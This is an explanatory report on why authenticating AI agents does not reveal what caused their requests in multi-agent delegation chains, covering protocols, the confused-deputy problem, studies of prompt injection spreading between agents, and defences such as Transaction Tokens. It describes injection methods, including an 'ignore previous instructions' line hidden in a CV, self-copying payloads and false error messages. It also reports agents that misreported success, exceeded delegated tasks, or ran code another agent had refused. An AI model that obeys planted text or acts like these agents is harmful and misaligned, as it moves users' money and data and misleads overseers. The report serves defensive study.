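# Authenticated Identity and Compromised Intent in Chains of Delegating AI Agents

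## What authentication proves about an AI agent and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and calls tools to do it, such as a database, an email account, or a payment system. It may also delegate work to other agents. When a job passes through several agents, the one that finally moves the money or deletes the file may never have dealt with the person who requested the job, and has only a message from another program. Cryptography can verify which program sent that message, but not whether the sender was still acting on the person's request or following an attacker's instructions that it had picked up from something it read.

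In computer security, a principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority can stand behind a request. Delegation passes a task, and the authority to carry it out, from one principal to another. A delegation chain is the sequence of principals from the user to the agent that acts, and each step in it is a hop. Upstream means nearer to the user who began the task, and downstream means nearer to the final action.

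### Two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server. The application that hosts the agent runs an MCP client, which calls a tool by sending its name to the server. MCP usually handles permission through OAuth, the web's standard way for people to let an application use their account without giving it their password. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the parties involved as a user, a host application, clients, servers, the authorization servers that issue tokens, and any underlying databases or services. The July 2026 version tightened the rules on what each authorization server can attest to but, according to Tabata, introduced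 no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent, which may have had no earlier contact with the first, reads the card and sends the first agent a task. A2A does not describe what the receiving agent then does inside its own process, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

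An important security difference between the protocols is that an MCP call names the tool, while an A2A request has no field for the operation. A rule such as "this agent may not call the refund tool" can therefore be checked against an MCP call. The agent receiving an A2A request has to work out what the sender wants from free-form content, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, and the protocol leaves the permission logic to whoever builds that agent.

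### What a signature and a token prove

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a short digest of its exact bytes and combines the digest with the private key. The receiver recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If even one digit of the message has changed, the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what happened before the signing.

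Signature checks on agent cards catch some attacks but not others. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. A signature check catches this. In another attack, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model that will read them. If the card's rightful owner put them there, the signature is still valid. "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity," Ghumare writes. After the check, the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

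A bearer token is a simpler credential, a string of characters that an authorization server issues and the agent attaches to each request. The receiver checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for this purpose. Ghumare's sample A2A request consists of little more than such a token and one line of English asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without tolls. Anyone with a copy of the token can use it, hence the name "bearer". To limit misuse, the Model Context Protocol specification requires a server to check that a token was issued specifically for that server.

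Stronger tokens require the sender to prove that it also holds a matching key, so a thief who has only the token string can't use them. But the rightful holder can still send the wrong request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, notes that possession of a key does not show that the model selected a tool for an authorized purpose.

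### Four questions about a request

A service that receives a request from an agent has four things to find out, and people often run them together.

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and signatures and tokens do this well. For an agent, the sender's identity may be a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that belongs to a running program instead of a person.

Authorization determines whether an agent may take a particular action. OAuth commonly expresses permissions as scopes, which are short labels such as "email.send". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a label doesn't specify a recipient or a task, or limit the content. An agent with the "email.send" scope can therefore send anything to anyone.

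An agent seldom acts for itself, so a service may want to know which user started the chain of delegation. Token exchange, in which a program swaps one token for another suited to the next step in the chain, can preserve that information, but many deployments lose it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

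None of the credentials described so far establishes what caused an agent to make a request. The token is the same whether the agent used it because of what the user asked or because of a sentence on a web page.

The last two questions are easy to merge, but they are distinct, because every link in a chain back to a human decision can be genuine while the action at the end of it has a different source. An O'Reilly article by a developer of one of the proposed identity protocols for agents separates which agent is calling from what the agent may access, but combines the last two questions. It asks whether a downstream action legitimately derives from an upstream instruction, with a verifiable chain back to a human decision.

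The same article describes a payment system in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment, the bookkeeper asks a banking agent, and the banking agent checks only that its caller is a bookkeeper with permission to ask. That is a sound way to keep banking authority out of the bookkeeper's hands, but it also means the banking agent accepts the bookkeeper's requests without further checks. Because the bookkeeper reads invoices from strangers, a malicious invoice could manipulate it into requesting a payment that the banking agent would then make.

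### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the system, by writing something that it will later process. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

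David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and predicts the next token from all of them. Training and markup can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but David C argues that they impose a distinction the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

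A hijacked agent is one that has followed such text and now pursues an attacker's goal while still holding its own valid credentials. Nobody has stolen its key, and it signs the attacker's request just as it signs any other.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

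Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX, so that it could store statistics there on which language features people used. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user supplied that name as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

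The operating system identified the requesting program and applied its rule correctly, and no identity was forged. In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse all output outside the user's own directory, or all output to SYSX, because users with access to those places may have good reason to write there. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The user gives the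 compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler uses it to write the output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give one to the compiler.

AI agents closely resemble Hardy's compiler, but they are harder to protect. The compiler received the attacker's file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could specify which authority should govern it. An agent encounters the attacker's request inside a document it has every reason to read, and a probabilistic model decides how to treat it. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's authority is spread over users, operators, programs and services, whereas Hardy had one machine. David C argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the people who deploy it have to limit the damage its confusion can cause.

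### Dana's invoice

Consider an invented case.

1. Dana asks a coordinator agent to pay a supplier's €400 invoice.
2. The coordinator delegates the job to an invoice agent, which reads invoices and requests payments.
3. The invoice agent opens a document in which an attacker has planted text. The text is an instruction to send €4,000 to a new account.
4. The invoice agent asks a payment agent for that transfer, and signs the request.
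5. The payment agent checks the signature. It is valid, as is every other signature in the chain.

The payment agent can answer the first three of the four questions. The request came from the invoice agent. The invoice agent may request supplier payments, and we'll assume that €4,000 is within its usual limit. It is working on a task that Dana began, so the chain leads back to her. The payment agent can't answer the fourth question, because nothing in the message shows that a stranger's sentence caused the request.

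Vargas, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their talk *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems* on a very similar story. They gave the talk at the June meeting of IFIP Working Group 10.4, a group of researchers in dependable computing. A user, Sam, logs in with a passkey and asks an assistant to summarise her email and draft replies. An invoice in her inbox contains five hundred words of hidden instructions. The authentication works perfectly, but an agent three hops downstream starts a wire transfer Sam didn't ask for, and the audit log attributes it to her.

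The speakers blame missing identity and authorization controls. Sam's assistant had no identity of its own, every downstream agent received her full authority, and the agents accepted one another by name. Those are real faults, and the speakers call such failures "identity problems wearing AI clothing". Yet they also concede that with the remaining engineering gaps closed, an assistant could still do something "authentic, permitted, and wrong". Sam asked for draft replies, and a planted instruction could produce a draft that breaks no rule but leaks the details of a meeting. That concession is hard to reconcile with calling these failures identity problems. Dana's agents all have identities, and every hop is on record.

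### Authority and origin

Surapani and colleagues make what is missing clearer by separating two graphs that discussions of agent security tend to conflate. The first records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The second records where content came from and where it can flow. Its sources include the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool output.

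For Dana's invoice, the authority graph runs from Dana to the coordinator, then to the invoice agent, then to the payment agent, and it looks normal. The content graph has two branches that meet at the invoice agent, one from Dana's typed request and one from the attacker through the document. The new account number came through the attacker's branch.

Surapani and colleagues locate the problem of prompt injection in tools and data sources, which appear in both graphs. An agent needs permission to read an email inbox, for example, but anyone can send text to it. They argue that when an agent calls a tool, the system should check the first graph to find what authority is available and the second to find whether the content behind the action is entitled to use it. On this view, the harm an injection can do depends on how much authority the agent has when the text reaches it, and hardly at all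 on how clever the text is.

Their own worked example also involves an invoice, but it is an easier case. A user authorizes an agent only to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains planted text, and the agent sends a payment request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. Checking the authority graph carefully would stop this because nobody granted the right to pay, whereas in Dana's case paying is part of the assigned task.

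The review proposes a framework but reports no experiment testing it. The delegation graph is easier to draw than the influence graph because each delegation is a separate event that can leave a signed record. Influence happens inside the model, where Dana's request and the attacker's text share a context, and an ordinary message log does not show which of them produced the payment request.

Instead of tracing influence, one could assume the worst. David C relays such a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The rule would have prevented the €4,000 payment from Dana's account, because a supplier has no right to order payments from it, and neither would an agent that had read a supplier's document. But it would also have blocked the €400 payment she wanted, since the agent has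 to read the invoice to pay it. The €4,000 contradicts the sum Dana named, but she never named an account. The invoice is the natural place to look for one, and the attacker's account number contradicts nothing she said.

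## How a hijacked agent misleads the agents after it

The payment agent that sends €4,000 to the attacker's account has never heard from Dana. It has a signed message from the invoice agent that amounts to "Dana wants this paid". To act on the message, the payment agent has to infer "Dana wants this" from "the invoice agent says that Dana wants this". Computer scientists worked out what that inference requires long before AI agents existed.

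*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a logic for deciding who a request comes from when it has passed through several machines. In its running example, a user logs in to a workstation and starts a program there, which then asks a server on another machine for a file.

### What it takes to believe a messenger

In this logic, "A says s" means only that the system can proceed as though principal A had made the statement s, even if A has never seen s. The statement can be a request, such as "read this file".

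"A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, we can conclude that B says it too. A cryptographic key speaks for its owner in this sense. If A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C.

A quotes B when A says that B says s. Lampson and colleagues warn that B may not have said s, because A "could be mistaken or lying".

In Dana's case, leaving out the coordinator for the moment, the payment agent can establish three things:

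1. A key says that Dana says "pay €4,000 to this account". The signature check shows this.
2. The key speaks for the invoice agent. A certificate shows this.
3. Therefore, the invoice agent says that Dana says "pay €4,000 to this account".

Cryptography goes no further. The logic has no general rule that leads from "A says s" to "s", and it couldn't have one, because any principal could then make a thing true by saying it. The one exception is called handoff. If A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A, since A is free to lend out its own voice. The invoice agent can't use handoff to speak for Dana, because the rule only lets it give away its own authority. So the payment agent needs another premise:

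4. The invoice agent, when it quotes Dana, speaks for Dana.
5. Therefore, Dana says "pay €4,000 to this account".

The fourth line has to come from Dana, or from someone who already speaks for her. In it, she hands off her authority to "the invoice agent quoting Dana", and from then on any statement the invoice agent attributes to her counts as hers.

Lampson and colleagues were more careful in their own system, where delegation creates a separate principal, which here would be "the invoice agent for Dana". Dana has to grant the delegation, the invoice agent has to accept it, and it lapses after, say, 30 minutes unless she renews it. A server can give "the invoice agent for Dana" fewer rights than it gives Dana. The logic also allows a narrower "speaks for" that covers only some statements, such as requests to read a file. These rules limit what a bad messenger can do, but they don't help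 the server find out whether the messenger is quoting accurately. Because "the invoice agent for Dana" has permission to order supplier payments, the transfer would still go through.

Suppose the invoice agent reads the attacker's document. Its key hasn't changed hands, so the first two lines still hold. The fourth holds too, because Dana did delegate the job and the delegation hasn't lapsed. Lampson and colleagues also let a machine certify which program it is running by giving a digest of the program's code, but planted text changes what an agent does without changing its code. Every premise therefore still holds, and the payment agent validly derives that Dana says "pay €4,000", although she never said it. The fourth premise was accepted because someone expected the invoice agent to quote Dana faithfully. The agent no longer does, and nothing in the message shows this.

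With the coordinator back in the chain, the payment agent needs two premises of this kind, that the coordinator quotes Dana faithfully and that the invoice agent quotes the coordinator faithfully. Each further hop adds another premise, and a single unfaithful messenger can attribute to Dana a statement Dana never made.

### How the risk adds up

By a simple estimate, longer chains are more likely to contain a hijacked agent. Suppose each agent has a probability p of being hijacked during a job, independently of the others. All n agents then stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one is hijacked with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one hijacking is 9.6% for five agents and 18.3% for ten.

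The estimate's weak point is that it assumes each agent is fooled independently of the others. Agents in a chain often run on the same model, and text that fools one copy is likely to fool the next. In the extreme case, where either all of the agents are fooled or none is, the chance that at least one is fooled stays at 2% however long the chain is.

A common safeguard is to have a second agent review the first one's requests. If each agent is fooled in one job out of 50 and their failures are independent, both will be fooled in only one job out of 2,500. But if the same text always fools both, they will fail together in one job out of 50, and the review adds no protection.

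Agents also read each other's output, so the risk to one depends on what happened to the one before it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested how models revise their answers after seeing those of other agents. Models that started out right were more likely to switch to a wrong answer the others agreed on than models that started out wrong were to switch to a correct one. Models were also more likely to choose an agent's answer when that agent was labelled an authority, whether or not the answer was correct.

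The estimate also covers only how often agents are hijacked, not how often harm follows. Some agents in a chain never read anything from outside, and some hijacked agents can't do anything dangerous. Researchers have had to build chains and attack them to learn how often a compromise at one end leads to an action at the other.

### Getting past the first agent

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed early on that a hijacked agent can mislead the agents after it, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now long out of date. In its pipelines, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it refined the output as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. One kind of planted text told the first agent what to say to the second. The other also told every agent to copy the whole text into its own output.

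When all the agents could see the full message history, self-copying text was generally better than plain text at delivering scams, malware links and altered content. Its success rate was about 14% higher on GPT-4o, and it was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5. Self-copying mattered more when each agent saw only part of the history, because plain text often failed to get beyond the second agent. Self-copying text kept spreading, although its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared history.

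Stealing data required hijacking at least three agents: one that read the document, one that could open the database, and one that wrote code. In the longer pipelines with a shared history, the self-copying text was slightly less effective at this than the plain text, probably because each agent had to reproduce the text as well as carry out its part of the theft. GPT-4o ignored planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but once hijacked, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the attack more reliably.

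Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 chatting agents. When the planted text also inflated the score that determines which memories an agent recalls, one infected agent infected all the others within about five turns in the smallest town and about eleven in the largest. Without the inflated score, the infection died out.

Malicious text can get past the first agent without copying itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack on the status reports that agents send each other. In such systems, a coordinating agent typically asks other agents to open files and web pages, reads their reports and decides what to do next. The attackers' page displayed a false error message stating that the content would open only if the system ran it as a program. The agent that fetched the page reported the error, as it should.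 The coordinator treated the error as a fact about the task and told another agent to run the code. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as a trusted agent's report, and identify it as a case of the confused deputy.

The researchers tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. They varied the wording of the user's request and of the false error, and ran each combination ten times. Code from a malicious web page ran 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models, depending on the framework and the type of coordination. With GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen configuration, it ran every time. GPT-4o never complied when they openly asked for the same kind of code to be run.

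Three injection texts from earlier research worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is a different kind from prompt injection. The two overlap more than they suggest, since a false error message that steers an agent is itself a planted instruction. Still, the comparison shows that a system can ignore direct commands and still be highly vulnerable to false reports.

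Some individual runs are more alarming than the averages. In several, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code. In another, the coding agent refused to produce the malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, adding a comment not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. One agent's refusal protects the user only if the agents pass it down the chain as reliably as they pass the request.

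### Requests from a colleague

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that models scrutinize other agents less than they scrutinize people. They tried to get each of 18 models current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to install malware by three routes. In the first, the user typed the malicious request. In the second, an ordinary user asked a harmless question, and the agent retrieved a document with hidden instructions. In the third, the agent that retrieved the document could not run commands on the computer, and passed the command to a second agent that could.

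The direct request worked on 17 of the 18 models, the document on 15, and the request from a fellow agent on all 18. In the two document-based attacks, the user still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong.

The percentages quoted from this work (94.4%, 83.3% and 100%) are shares of models, not success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six malicious prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. That standard is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes differences between the routes harder to see. The difference is clearer with the most effective prompt for each route, which worked on 78% of the models through a document and on all of them through a fellow agent.

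The claim that models refuse a user and then obey an agent is based on very few cases. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user every time and then ran the command for a fellow agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the command in the document but ran it for both the user and the fellow agent.

Trust between agents is not the only possible explanation either, although Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design isolates it. The second agent's whole job was to execute the instructions it received, and it received the bare command without the urgent demands that surrounded it in the document. A model might well treat a clean command as less suspicious no matter who sent it. For the people who run such systems, the distinction hardly matters, because the first agent had removed the signs that could have warned the second.

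A smaller follow-up gives some support to the more mundane explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that could only test a network connection, and retested three of the models. Attacks through the user and through the document still got the extra command into the tool. The attack through a fellow agent failed because the second agent took only the network address it needed from the request. When the researchers used a tool whose options could themselves run commands, the attack through a fellow agent worked again on all three models. So an agent with a narrow enough task can filter another agent's request incidentally.

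*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a claim of prior approval backfired. The pipeline has a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor that carries it out on a database of emails. All model calls went to Gemma 4, an open model. The attacker planted a document saying that someone had already reviewed and approved the task. This did not get an unsafe action executed in any trial, even with the other protections off. It made the validator so strict that it also rejected 59% of the legitimate tasks.

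The planted approval was conspicuous, as Safin and colleagues acknowledge, and a subtler one might have passed. A planted account number, like the one in Dana's invoice, contains no claim of approval, so such a validator would have much less to detect.

Their other attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything, and all 24 unsafe tasks reached execution in each of three rounds. This result reflects the design more than the behavior of models, since no model was left to reject a task. A more informative test also gave the routine the key for signing approvals. Requiring a signed approval made no difference, because the routine could sign, but a separate check of each action against a written policy stopped every unsafe task. In the experiment's terms, the validator's judgment had failed completely but no harm followed, so measuring only final actions would have missed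 the compromise.

Most experiments that test an attack do not also test a defence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts 44 whose main contribution is an evaluation. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and only 16 also test a defence. The tasks also tend to be short. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) provides a benchmark that follows a compromise through one long task, from the first message to the damage at the end.

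### Spread among newer models

In 2026, two groups tested whether an attack can keep moving from agent to agent on much newer models, and one group was more alarmed by its results than the other.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have no direct contact. For example, Alice asks her assistant to read a report and later to write a handover note, which Bob's assistant then reads. The attack begins with one poisoned file. The assistant that reads it stores the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to send every file it later writes through an outside service run by the attacker. That service inserts a new copy of the planted text into each file. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people and ran each group twice with each model, using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants.

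| Model | Share of assistants that took on the attacker's goal | Runs in which the attack reached a fourth assistant in a row | Chance that a clean assistant took on the goal after reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

The compounding estimate treats the agents' risks as independent, so the second agent's risk is 2% whether or not the first has been hijacked. In the last column, a single file from an infected assistant raised that risk to between 69% and 100%.

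The researchers also estimated the probability that an attack that has reached one assistant will go on to reach another, assuming this probability is constant. After correcting for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended, they got 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At Luna's rate, half of the surviving chains die out every two hops, while 85% of DeepSeek's chains were still active at the seventh hop. Spread was limited mainly because infected assistants didn't always reproduce the planted text in what they wrote, so clean assistants came across it in only 18% to 55% of their reads.

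An attacker would need considerable effort to match these results. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model with the help of an AI agent, and needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about one time in five. The attack also works only if assistants are allowed to send files to unknown services, as they are by default in OpenClaw. A ready-made classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

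*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an infected agent could spread an idea by persuasion. The agent was placed in a team of six working on a shared coding project, where it sent messages promoting an idea, which ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. An evolutionary search had selected the infected agent's instructions for how well the idea spread. The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but did not spread at all among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, few ideas got through. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

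Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran longer chains, in which two agents met, exchanged messages and then kept only their files. An idea that infects a new agent with probability p at each meeting will tend to spread exponentially if infected agents meet more than 1/p others, or more than five when p is 20%. Some ideas survived ten hops, but many changed on the way. One message about the importance of American technology became a note about the reliability of Linux and kept spreading as well as before. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk "real but currently limited".

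The two results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. An attack decays when agents pass it on in their own words, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* found the same thing when its assistants had to carry the planted text from memory. The outside service prevented this decay by restoring the text at every hop. But decay gives little protection to a chain such as Dana's, because the invoice agent only has to pass on an account number, and agents copy account numbers exactly.

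### Attacks on real products

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in October 2025 that an agent can also mislead the agent that delegated work to it. A2A lets two agents hold a conversation over several turns. In Unit 42's demonstration, a user's financial assistant asked a remote research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious, though it was truthful about its identity, and it slipped in questions and requests before delivering the news. In one version the assistant revealed its conversation history and its instructions, and in another it bought shares that the user hadn't asked for. Unit 42 called this agent session smuggling. It built both agents itself, and the attack needs no flaw in A2A.

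A month later, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described a weakness in the AI agents of ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle internal requests. Under the default settings, agents on the same team could find each other and hand over work. Someone with few privileges could write instructions into a record and wait for a more privileged employee to ask an agent about it. The agent that read the record had little power, but it could pass the instructions to a more powerful agent, which could change other records or send data out by email. The agents ran with the employee's privileges rather than the attacker's. Costello called this attack second-order prompt injection. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

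A real attack compromised Cline, a popular coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on their public code repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could make this agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with stored files that the release process would reuse, and so obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan published his findings on 9 February. On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. The package registry had accepted the release because the token was valid.

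Self-copying text has so far had less effect outside the laboratory. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged while it was training its models against attacks, but had affected only simulated tools.

An agent's intent can also go wrong without an attacker. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a simulated software pipeline in which agents overstepped their delegated tasks, mostly citing their reward or their standing against a rival. Whoever receives a request from such an agent still sees the same valid credentials.

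## Workload identity and the lesson of service meshes

Companies that run large websites faced an earlier form of this problem that didn't involve AI. During the 2010s, many of them split their software into dozens or hundreds of small programs, called services, that call one another over a network. Services often accepted any call from inside the company's network, so an intruder who got into one machine could reach almost everything.

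A service mesh replaces that blanket trust with an identity check on every call. It usually runs a small program, called a proxy, beside each service. The services send their calls as before, while the proxies encrypt them, verify which service is at each end, and enforce rules such as "only the checkout service may call the payment service". Istio and Linkerd are two widely used meshes.

### How a program proves which program it is

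The proxies use mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present a certificate. When a browser opens a secure website, only the site presents one. In a certificate, a recognised authority states that a public key belongs to a particular name. Each proxy proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from the start of that connection.

Machine addresses make poor names for certificates because services move between machines. SPIFFE, an open standard, defines names of the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. A trust domain is a group of systems under one set of security rules, such as a company's production network. The path identifies one running program in that domain.

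SPIRE is software that issues SPIFFE credentials. It doesn't ask a program for a password, since someone would then have to store and protect the password. It examines the program from outside:

1. An administrator registers rules in advance, for example that a program started from a certain software image under a certain account is the invoice service.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
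3. When a program requests a credential, the helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling. It collects facts such as the process's account, its software image or a digest of its executable file.
4. If the facts match a rule, the program receives a private key and a certificate with its SPIFFE name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

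Engineers call this kind of check attestation. Because credentials expire so quickly, a stolen one soon becomes worthless.

Mutual TLS covers only one connection at a time. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that load balancers and other intermediaries often end one encrypted connection and open another. The original caller's identity can be lost when this happens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is therefore also developing ways for a program to sign each request.

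### Whose request is it?

A service can prove its own identity in all these ways without proving which user it is working for. Google described this gap in a 2017 overview of its infrastructure, using Gmail as the example. Gmail looks up its users' contacts, so the contacts service has to accept calls from Gmail. If that is the only rule, Gmail can request anyone's contacts at any time. An intruder who took over Gmail's servers could make up a request from any user, and the call would still be properly authenticated.

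Google's answer was the end-user context ticket. When a user's request arrives, a central identity service checks the user's login and issues a short-lived ticket that names the user. Gmail attaches the ticket to its call to the contacts service, which returns only that user's contacts. Gmail can't make tickets itself, so an intruder there can get only the contacts of users whose requests are passing through at the time.

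In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, Gmail quotes its users when it sends requests to the contacts service. The service no longer has to rely on Gmail to report correctly who the user is, but it still relies on Gmail for what the user wants. If a ticket named only the user, an intruder in Gmail could copy the whole address book of someone who had merely opened a message.

### Transaction Tokens

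*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) extends the idea from the user's identity to the details of the request. It is an Internet-Draft, an IETF working document that expires after six months unless updated, and the OAuth working group is developing it as a future standard. Version 11 dates from July 2026. In the draft's running example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares.

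1. The order reaches the broker's gateway with an ordinary OAuth access token.
2. The gateway sends a request to the broker's Transaction Token Service. The request contains the access token, the purpose, the details of the order, and circumstances such as the customer's internet address.
3. The token service authenticates the gateway, checks that the gateway may have such a token, validates the access token, and decides what the new token will contain. Then it signs the new token.
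4. The gateway attaches the token to its call to the first internal service.
5. Each service checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, and decides whether the token justifies the call. It passes the same token on, unchanged, with any further calls.

Each trust domain has exactly one token service. The token in the example is valid for six minutes and contains these fields, along with its times of issue and expiry:

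| Field | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique identifier for the transaction | A random string |
| `sub` | The principal behind the transaction | The customer |
| `aud` | The trust domain where the token is valid | The broker's systems |
| `scope` | The purpose | Trading stocks |
| `tctx` | The details of the request | Buy, Microsoft, 100 |
| `rctx` | The circumstances of the request | Internet address, login by face recognition |
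| `req_wl` | The program that asked for the token | The gateway |

A service along the chain cannot alter any field of the token without breaking the signature, but it can ask the token service for a replacement. The replacement must keep the same transaction, principal and trust domain. It may add details or permit less than the original, but it must not permit more.

A compromised service in the middle of the chain therefore can't turn an order for 100 shares into one for 10,000, or charge it to another customer, as long as the service that places the order checks the call against the token. The draft leaves that check to each service.

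Dana would benefit too. If her token fixed the sum at €400, the payment agent could reject the €4,000 transfer. But the attacker could ask for €400 instead. Dana named no account, so her token contains none, and the invoice agent takes one from the document. The invoice agent could also request a replacement token with that account number added. Unless the token service had a rule against this, it would sign a token containing the attacker's account number.

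The share order also has the advantage of arriving as separate fields for the action, the stock and the quantity. Dana typed a sentence, which a program has to turn into fields before anyone can sign them. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for permission, but their draft does not cover the method.

### Why the token stops at the border

A service must reject a Transaction Token from another trust domain. The token would often make little sense outside the domain that issued it, because its user identifier only has to be unique within that domain and its purpose labels follow that domain's own scheme. It may also contain internal information that outsiders shouldn't see.

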